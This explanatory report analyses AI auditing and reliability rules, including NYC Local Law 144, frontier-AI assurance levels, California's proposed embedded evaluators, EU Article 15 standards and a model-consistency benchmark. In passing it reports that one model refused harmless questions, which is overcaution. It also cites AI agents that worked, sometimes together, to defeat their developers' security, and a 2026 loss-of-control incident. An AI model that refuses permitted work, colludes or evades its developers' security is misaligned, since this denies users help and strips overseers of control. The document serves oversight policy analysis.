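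The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, instead examined the department that enforces the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, published in December 2025, reports that the department waited for complaints and received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the department. The department had also reviewed the websites and notices of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

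The gap between one and 17 suggests that the department lacked either the skill or the will to look closely. Still, the Comptroller's staff had to call their findings "potential" because, like the students, they were looking at these companies from outside.

Relying on complaints works particularly badly for this law because rejected applicants usually don't know whether a person or a program rejected them. The notice is supposed to tell them, so an employer that omits it also removes the main way anyone would discover the omission.

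The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer as much as $546,500. That would be a reasonable deterrent for most employers if they thought they were likely to be caught.

### How employers decide that the law doesn't apply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. The department's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person.

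Suppose a company ranks candidates by combining a résumé score from a program with a score from a human interviewer. The company needs an audit if the program's score counts for 51 percent, but not if it counts for 50 percent, because then neither score outweighs the other. A company could also say that its recruiters "consider" the program's score without giving it a fixed weight. If those recruiters never call anyone who scores below 70, they might be letting the program decide, but an outsider would have to watch them work to know.

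The employer makes this judgement itself, in private. It doesn't have to register its tools, explain why it considers them exempt, or even state that it uses any. So the rule's precise formula applies only if the employer first answers yes to a vague question about itself, and it benefits from answering no.

The same discretion may distort the published audits. Nearly all of those that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or an employer whose private test produced a ratio of, say, 0.6 may have reconsidered the definition and concluded that its tool was exempt. The published audits can't show which explanation is right, and more audits wouldn't help much as long as employers choose whether to publish them.

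*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with people who worked under the law, reports that industry lobbying led to the narrow definition and that most companies then considered their tools exempt. The auditors interviewed struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that make the tools, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

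One inexpensive fix would be for the city to require every employer above a certain size to file a short annual statement listing its hiring software and explaining why it considers any tool exempt. Filing a false statement would itself be a violation, and inspectors could easily spot employers that hadn't filed. The statements would give inspectors a place to start, though they wouldn't make the impact ratio a better measure of fairness.

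### What an audit of an AI company would have to cover

A bias audit examines one product with one formula. Frontier AI companies are harder to audit because much of the risk lies outside the products customers use, for example in models used only in-house or in how well the company protects against theft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable audit. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run policy research at OpenAI and now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits.

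They divide the auditor's work into verification and evaluation. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, for example that a training run used the amount of compute the company reported. Evaluation means measuring or analysing a system or a company. An auditor would do both, with secure access to non-public information, and would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, poor information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

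The paper treats the company, rather than the model, as the unit to audit. A model that passes every test might still be dangerous if the company guards its weights poorly or if managers press the safety team to sign off before a launch. So the auditor might need to examine the training process, the division of compute between projects and the records of board decisions, and to interview staff.

An auditor who has spent an afternoon with a chatbot and one who has spent a year inside the company could both publish something called an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much a reader may rely on the result:

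| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of existing practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
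| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's assurances for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent running on its own computers, an auditor at the first level might test the monitor on sample cases and accept the company's word that the monitor runs everywhere. At the second level, the auditor could also read internal logs and interview the engineers who maintain the monitor. At the fourth, the auditor would have to rule out the possibility that the company has a hidden cluster of chips and hands over edited logs. Nobody yet has a practical way to do that for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

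The best outside testing so far reaches only the first level, and much outside testing falls short of it. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers do grant deeper access, they usually negotiate each contract individually, and they can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. Even under this arrangement, government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before a model's release, and the developers then dealt with them.

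An audit also goes out of date. Local Law 144 accepts an audit for a year, even if the vendor rewrites the tool a week later. For frontier AI, the paper proposes that each finding should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. Auditors would occasionally review slow-moving matters in depth, such as how a company makes decisions. They would also carry out new reviews after a release or an incident, and use automated checks for anything that changes daily.

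### California moves toward evaluators inside the companies

California has come close to requiring audits before. The vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's digest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that legislators dropped a similar requirement from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns.

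In September 2026 the state instead passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety. The agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to take the first steps in selecting and regulating them, according to a bill digest from CalMatters. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires frontier developers to give auditors access. A California Senate analysis said the register would be useful "should such auditing be required by law in the future".

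Later that month, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited attempts to make bioweapons with AI and agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. Newsom convened experts to propose stronger laws, and their recommendations appeared in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations include baseline standards set by the state rather than by the companies, and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

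Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill along these lines on 7 December. The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act (the ASSURE Act, or AB 1) would amend SB 53. Its most unusual feature is the "embedded evaluator", an outside examiner whom the state would assign to work at a large developer on a continuing basis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor. It is still only a bill, and Mowshowitz, who strongly supports it, expects its authors to fix some technical problems first.

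AB 1 would define a "large frontier developer" as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). SB 53 uses revenue instead. A start-up with $400 million in revenue, too small for SB 53's heavier duties, would fall under AB 1's if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research. The bill would also lower the compute threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz.

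Both measures are harder for a company to interpret in its own favour than New York's test of how much a tool assists a decision. A developer could still argue over which salaries and chips count as "frontier" research, but a company that spends $2 billion a year on large models can't plausibly conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The bill treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, as one of those risks. It also widens the definition of a critical safety incident to include the kind of loss of control that occurred in the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours instead of 15 days, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

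The evaluators would independently oversee all this at the large developers. According to Bauer-Kahan's summary, the state would choose them, but the summary doesn't cover who would pay them, which records they could open, or what would protect them if a company disliked their conclusions. The bill has a separate section on such logistics. Whether the audits reach AAL-2 or stay at AAL-1 will depend largely on these details. An evaluator who works on site but has no right to read the training logs would know little more than an outside tester does now.

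The bill would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that those orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. New York's law is much weaker, since it lets an employer keep using a tool with a very poor ratio. But the California power is meant for emergencies, and an evaluator is more likely to find an ordinary failing, such as a monitoring system that misses one alarm in five. For those failings, the state would have to rely on the bill's sections on compliance and penalties.

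Congress might override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years after enactment, but nobody has formally introduced it yet.

### Would auditors know what to look for?

Financial auditors can check accounts because accountants have agreed on how to keep them, but frontier AI has no comparable standards. If an evaluator concludes that a company's defences against misuse are too weak, the company can fairly ask what standard they were judged by. Brundage and colleagues accept this point and write that audits need meaningful safety standards and strong incentives for companies to comply with them.

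The objection has much less force against verification. An auditor doesn't need an agreed theory of safety to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether it released the same model it tested, or whether anybody overruled the safety team. The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had skipped the ratings in its own framework was a matter of verification, and an evaluator inside the company could have settled it in a day or two. Evaluation itself needs criteria, and someone has to set them. California's November recommendations give that job to the state, which is better than letting each company set its own, but experts still disagree about what the standards should be.

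Local Law 144 also suggests some caution about demanding precise criteria too soon. Any analyst could apply New York's formula, but employers could satisfy it with tools that were unfair in ways it didn't measure. If regulators set a list of required AI tests early, developers could similarly train their models to pass while leaving problems the tests don't measure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own metrics and to protect some criteria from gaming. This makes audits less predictable for companies and heavily dependent on the quality of the individual auditor.

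### Finding enough of them

Good auditors are scarce. They need to understand machine learning, computer security and how organisations go wrong, and most people who understand machine learning can earn far more at the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers, and consortia that pool expertise when no single firm has enough. They also want public buyers and insurers to ask for audits, so that a market develops. All of this will take time. California's other December bill, SB 27, would require independent verification of companies' compute reports only from October 2028, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

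AB 1's narrow scope limits the number of evaluators it requires. Local Law 144 could apply to every employer in a city of more than eight million people, while few companies spend over $100 million a year on frontier AI research. Placing five evaluators at each of 15 such companies would take 75 people. Finding that many qualified people should be possible in a field this size, though they would be expensive to hire. The shortage would become much worse if the law covered every company that builds on frontier models.

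### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Auditor independence is probably the most serious problem. An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and the company has a reason to choose a lenient auditor. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes today's AI evaluators as professionals who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them.

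Research on industrial pollution provides unusually good evidence on this question. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their emissions checked each year by an outside auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors more for accurate reports.

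Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer buy a good report.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without the central fund or the repeat measurements. AB 1 clearly includes assignment by the state. Repeat measurement would be the hardest part to copy, because a second team can measure a chimney's emissions with a probe, but two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a company could contain its next model. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", which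 might do part of the work of repeat measurement. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Congress set up the board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

Examiners who work at one company for years may also come to see things its way, whoever pays them. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassigns the resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant after at most seven years. An AI company can change completely in 18 months, so the interval for its examiners would surely need to be shorter.

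Movement between the AI industry and its auditors creates a similar conflict. An early version of AB 1405, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025), included a 12-month rule on prior employment, and Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions. Longer waiting periods make auditors more independent but also harder to find, because people who have recently left a frontier company are often the best qualified to audit one.

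The field is so small that several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI models or might sell audits. These organisations would gain from a law that required more testing and auditing. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships. But legislators should probably also hear about the need for auditors from people who don't expect to work as auditors.

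### Keeping the secrets

Companies also worry that auditors will leak. A frontier model's weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce but would fit on a few hard drives, and a rival would pay well for a description of how a company trained them. Each additional person with access is someone a thief could bribe or hack. The public has reason to worry too, since whoever ends up with stolen weights could remove the safeguards.

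Companies in other industries routinely show their accounts to financial auditors and potential buyers, and let hired hackers probe their networks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Under their proposal, the public would get a redacted report, and the board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one. The version of AB 1405 summarised in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* forbids auditors to disclose information without authorisation.

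They also suggest, more questionably, that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share directly. An auditor who sees only a summary has to trust the program that wrote it and whoever operates the program, usually the company. That might be acceptable for an audit at the first or second level, but the higher levels are supposed to remove the need for that kind of trust.

Secrecy is also a reason to make audits compulsory. If audits are voluntary, a careful company pays for one and risks leaks, while a careless rival can make the same safety claims without one. A legal duty makes both bear the cost and the risk.

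### The two duties compared

| Question | Local Law 144 | AB 1, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | New York City employers and employment agencies whose hiring tools carry enough weight in the decision, as they judge it themselves | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations; embedded evaluators only for those spending over $100 million a year on frontier research |
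| What triggers the duty? | Using the tool to screen people for a job or promotion | Qualifying as a large developer, using a model internally, releasing it, or having a critical safety incident |
| What must they do, and by when? | Publish an audit summary before use, from an audit no more than a year old; notify candidates ten business days ahead | Assess catastrophic risk before internal use and release; accept state-assigned evaluators; report incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
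| How can an outsider check? | Look for an audit on the employer's website, though its absence proves nothing | Evaluators examine the company from inside, on the state's behalf |
| What follows a breach? | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily; no duty to fix or drop a biased tool | Penalties, and emergency orders that can suspend training, use or release |
| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes, if the employer has reliable data on applicants' sex and race | Yes for testing models and checking records; not for ruling out deliberate deception |

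## Reliability: the EU's accuracy and robustness requirement and the standards written for it

Auditors need criteria for evaluating AI systems, and the European Union has been trying to write some for reliability. Article 15 of its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The act doesn't define the appropriate level and leaves the details largely to engineers on standards committees. They were still working on those details in late 2026, which is partly why the EU has postponed the requirement.

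### What Article 15 requires

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, grading exams, credit scoring and policing. Annex I lists regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, in which AI may serve as a safety component. The duty falls on the "provider", usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

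Accuracy here means how often the system gets the right result. Robustness means how well it copes with faults and unexpected inputs, and cybersecurity means how well it resists deliberate attacks, such as tampering with its training data. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must also declare the system's accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use.

That declaration is the most concrete duty in the article, but the provider picks the metric. If 100 of 10,000 scans show a tumour, a program that calls every scan healthy is 99 percent accurate but finds no tumours. For other uses, nobody can fully measure accuracy. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

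The wording on robustness is no more precise. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which could mean much more than an "appropriate" level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that researchers had paid them little attention. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the article into yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has documented the system's error rates and whether it has recorded robustness test results. A provider could answer yes to both for a system that is wrong 40 percent of the time.

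### How a phrase becomes a test

The EU states a broad requirement in law and leaves the detail to a technical standard, as it has done for product safety since the 1980s. The Commission first sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, and national members comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows before publication.

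A published standard has special legal effect only once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks that the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a cited standard, known as a harmonised standard, gets a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers. In practice, an authority that doubts the provider's system has to show what is wrong with it, whereas a provider that doesn't follow a standard has to make its own case that its system's accuracy is "appropriate". Providers may comply in some other way, but few small companies will want to.

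In Kaplow's terms, the legislature wrote a standard and asked a committee to turn it into rules. This division of labour is sensible because engineers know more about testing than legislators do, and a technical document is easier to revise than a law. It also gives a private committee much influence over what the law means. A European Ombudsman case file records that a complainant questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

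The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (updated October 2026). CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they decided to skip the formal vote on any draft that did well at the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, so the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

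### One finished standard, on something else

CEN and CENELEC published the first standard written for the act, EN 18286, in July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. It covers quality management, the subject of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for how a provider defines, runs and maintains its quality management system. A company could have excellent testing procedures and still sell software that fails the tests.

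The standards that matter most for Article 15 are further behind. In 2025, JTC 21 was planning a single standard on accuracy and robustness, but it has since split the work into two projects. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's national standards body, DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. That is two days after Article 15 was originally due to take effect for Annex III systems. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists neither project among the committee's major work.

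The draft cybersecurity standard is further along. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, shows that it went to enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to enquiry the same month.

| Subject | Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in October |
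| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft, at enquiry from May |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft, at enquiry from May |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | In development; separate project from August |
| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | In development; separate project from August |

The accuracy standard will probably contain few numerical limits. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a summary of the draft, says the draft offers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector. DIN described the earlier joint draft as a set of "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning requirements for every sector, with a method for adapting them to particular uses. A committee writing for every sector could hardly choose one error rate for both exam grading and tumour detection. It is more likely to tell providers how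 to choose a metric, justify a target, test against it and record the result, which would leave the choice of number to the provider.

Other standards in development cover measurement methods, such as how to evaluate computer vision systems. They should at least make two providers' figures comparable, which would help a hospital choose between two scanners, though the hospital would still have to decide how many missed tumours it can accept.

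### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other guidance, with a latest possible start date. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set those dates, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

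Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products listed in Annex I, a year later than planned. The regulation cites late standards, late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. It also treats a system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

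A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date can generally keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A provider worried about Article 15 therefore has a good reason to release its product by November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes. This is an odd incentive for a law about reliability, since some of the changes providers might put off would be improvements.

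Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that the amendments left those demands in place. People who want stricter rules could also object to the delay. But enforcing "appropriate" in August 2026, with no standard on accuracy and some national authorities not yet in place, would have meant little more than asking providers whether they thought their systems were accurate. The risk with the fixed dates is that they will arrive even if JTC 21 has not finished.

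### A task with agreed numbers

Regulators have agreed on numerical limits for some automated systems. UN Regulation No. 157, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping. The car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself within its lane while the driver stands by to take over. The original version allowed the system to operate only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

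For the 60 km/h version, the car's sensors must have a forward range of at least 46 metres. At that speed, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front. If it asks the driver to take over and nobody responds, it must generally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop.

The regulation even says which collisions the car must avoid when another vehicle cuts in front of it. Provided that the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough, the system must prevent a crash whenever

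time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term on the right comes from the distance a car needs to lose its closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for a short delay before full braking. Suppose the automated car is doing 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 24 km/h. The closing speed is 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, so the limit is 10 ÷ 12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds. That is a gap of about 12 metres, and if the other car leaves more, the automated car must not hit it.

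Testers then check the system on a track. They put a stationary car, a motorcycle and a pedestrian dummy in its lane, have a vehicle cut in, and have the car in front swerve away to reveal an obstacle. Meeting the numerical limits isn't enough for approval, because the regulation also forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety analysis. The regulation evidently includes this broader rule because a list of specific situations might be incomplete, even for a car on a motorway.

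They could go this far because the task is narrow. The car does one thing on one type of road, braking distances follow from physics, and everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. Article 15 doesn't apply to such cars directly, because the AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to vehicle law. Sector-specific laws like this may also be the most promising place to set numerical requirements for AI in other fields.

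### Why general-purpose models are harder

A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, has no equivalent of a road type. The same model might summarise a contract and read an X-ray, and its developer can't list the situations it will face. There is also no single kind of failure to count, because an invented detail that is harmless in a short story is serious in a medical record.

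Article 15 avoids part of this problem by applying to a system with a stated purpose. If a company builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model, the tool is the high-risk system and the company must vouch for its accuracy at screening. The company can test the tool on CVs, but it didn't train the model, can't see inside it, and may find that the model behaves differently after an update. The amended act requires model suppliers to agree in writing with such companies on the information and technical access the suppliers will provide.

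According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for the general-purpose models themselves by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't carry a presumption of conformity.

### Measuring consistency

Researchers can measure the reliability of a general-purpose model, at least on chosen tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

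The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three close variants, with a name, layout or detail changed. The researchers wanted originals that were easy for people but not for machines, so they kept an original only if at least three of four people solved it without tools and at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then ran 18 models, nearly all newer than the questions, six times on each question.

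The usual score is the share of individual answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16. A model that answers three of the questions correctly on all six runs and gets the fourth wrong once has 23 right answers out of 24, or 96 percent. Its stricter score is only 33 percent, because four runs drawn at random from the six on the fourth question have a one in three chance of leaving out the wrong answer.

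| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind when both must be right every time. A few of those 29 points come from Opus refusing to answer harmless questions, which counts as a failure. Almost every model could answer at least one question in nearly every family, so failures rarely mean that a model lacks the ability entirely. Misreading images caused about 73 percent of the wrong answers.

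Reliability also depends on how much reasoning the model is set to do. With less reasoning before each answer, GPT-6.2 Astra's score for being right all 16 times fell from 92.4 to 74.3 percent. An accuracy figure in the instructions for use would mean little without the reasoning setting, and a provider that later lowered that setting to save money would need to test again.

The benchmark doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that models had gotten wrong. On the final set of original questions, a single person was right 90.8 percent of the time, and nobody tested whether people could get 16 out of 16. Google also used one of its own models to grade the answers, although OpenAI's models took the top two places.

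A regulator could use the method, but it would have to choose a pass mark. If it required 95 percent on the stricter score, none of the 18 models would pass. The regulator would also have to keep most of the questions secret, as Google does with 432 of the 544, or developers could train their models on the test.

### Small errors over a long task

Consistency matters most when a task has many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *p*ⁿ.

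Suppose an AI system assesses loan applications and reads 40 figures from scanned documents for each one. If it reads 99 percent of figures correctly, the chance that it reads an application without errors is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent. The provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99 percent while about a third of applications contained at least one wrong figure. To get 99 percent of applications entirely right, the system could misread only about one figure in 4,000. An accuracy standard could do a lot of good by requiring providers to report errors per application as well as per figure.

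The formula often underestimates reliability, because systems can catch their own mistakes. If a second check finds nine out of ten misread figures, the error rate per figure falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and 96 percent of the applications have no misread figures. An AI agent that writes software can run its code and fix what breaks, so it can finish jobs with far more steps than the formula predicts.

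Errors also tend to cluster. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on Humanity's First Exam with a single try at each question. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly 16 times in a row. It actually did so for 92.4 percent, mainly because it kept failing the same few questions. The model is therefore more consistent on the other questions, but asking it again is a poor check. Allowing it four tries at each question raised its score only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent.

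Using another company's model as the checker may not help much either. Kelly and colleagues found that different models often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, but the models had little trouble with the other three. Article 15 mentions backup systems as a way to achieve robustness, but a backup that makes the same mistakes adds little. For the loan documents, a simple program that checks whether the figures add up might catch more errors than a second AI model.

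### The six questions for Article 15

| Question | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring and AI safety components in medical devices |
| What triggers the duty? | Putting a system on the EU market or into service after the starting date, or significantly changing the design of an older one |
| What must they do, and by when? | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy; from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
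| How can an outsider check? | Customers can test the declared accuracy, and authorities can demand the technical documents; providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance |
| What follows a breach? | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the lower of the two for small companies); authorities can also order a system off the market |
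| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes for many narrow tasks, though the European standards on accuracy and robustness are unfinished; only in part for systems built on general-purpose models |

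## Interpretability: the duty to explain decisions, and readable reasoning in advanced models

A lender's software could meet every accuracy target and still leave rejected applicants without knowing why they were turned down. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and a 1976 amendment entitles rejected applicants to the reasons. Regulation B, the federal rule that sets out the details, applies whether a loan officer or a computer makes the decision.

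### Reasons for refusing credit

A lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the regulation, requires the "principal reasons" but no particular number of them. More than four are unlikely to help, according to the bureau's official commentary, which is also the source for the requirement.

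A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the commentary's example, in which the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The regulation also requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a requirement repeated in Bureau guidance reposted by Compliance Alliance, a firm that advises banks. There is no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't find out why its model refuses people therefore can't lawfully let the model refuse them, so the duty to send a letter also limits the kind of model a lender may use.

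Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors and approves anyone with at least 200 points. One applicant gets 145:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 55 | 60 | 72 |
| Card balances compared with limits | 30 | 52 | 60 |
| Time in current job | 45 | 48 | 46 |
| Time at current address | 15 | 41 | 28 |
| Total | 145 | 201 | 206 |

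The commentary lets the lender pick out the reasons by comparing the applicant with either average. Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant lost most on time at the address (26 points) and card balances (22 points). A lender that gives two reasons could then send this notice:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are your length of residence and your credit card balances relative to your credit limits.

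Compared with all applicants, however, the largest shortfalls are card balances (30 points) and late payments (17 points), so the notice would mention late payments and leave out the address. Both notices are lawful, and both follow from the real scores, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to fix. (If the lender gave three reasons, the two methods would name the same three, in a different order.)

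The applicant cannot learn from either notice how much any factor matters. If paying off the cards added 45 points, the applicant's total would rise to 190, and the lender would refuse again.

The duty is still in force, although the bureau has cut back other parts of Regulation B. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) does not list the notices among the changes in that year's final rule. The rule did remove the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be illegal because it fell much harder on one group, whatever the lender intended. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* says the change took effect on 21 July 2026. Without this test, the notice is less useful. If refusals for "length of residence" fall mostly on recent immigrants, they can still learn the reason, but they have lost one way to challenge it under this regulation.

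The notice is still easy to enforce by the standards of AI law. Lenders must keep records of most consumer applications for 25 months, so a bank examiner can compare the notice with the scores behind the decision. Applicants can also sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

### The European right to an explanation

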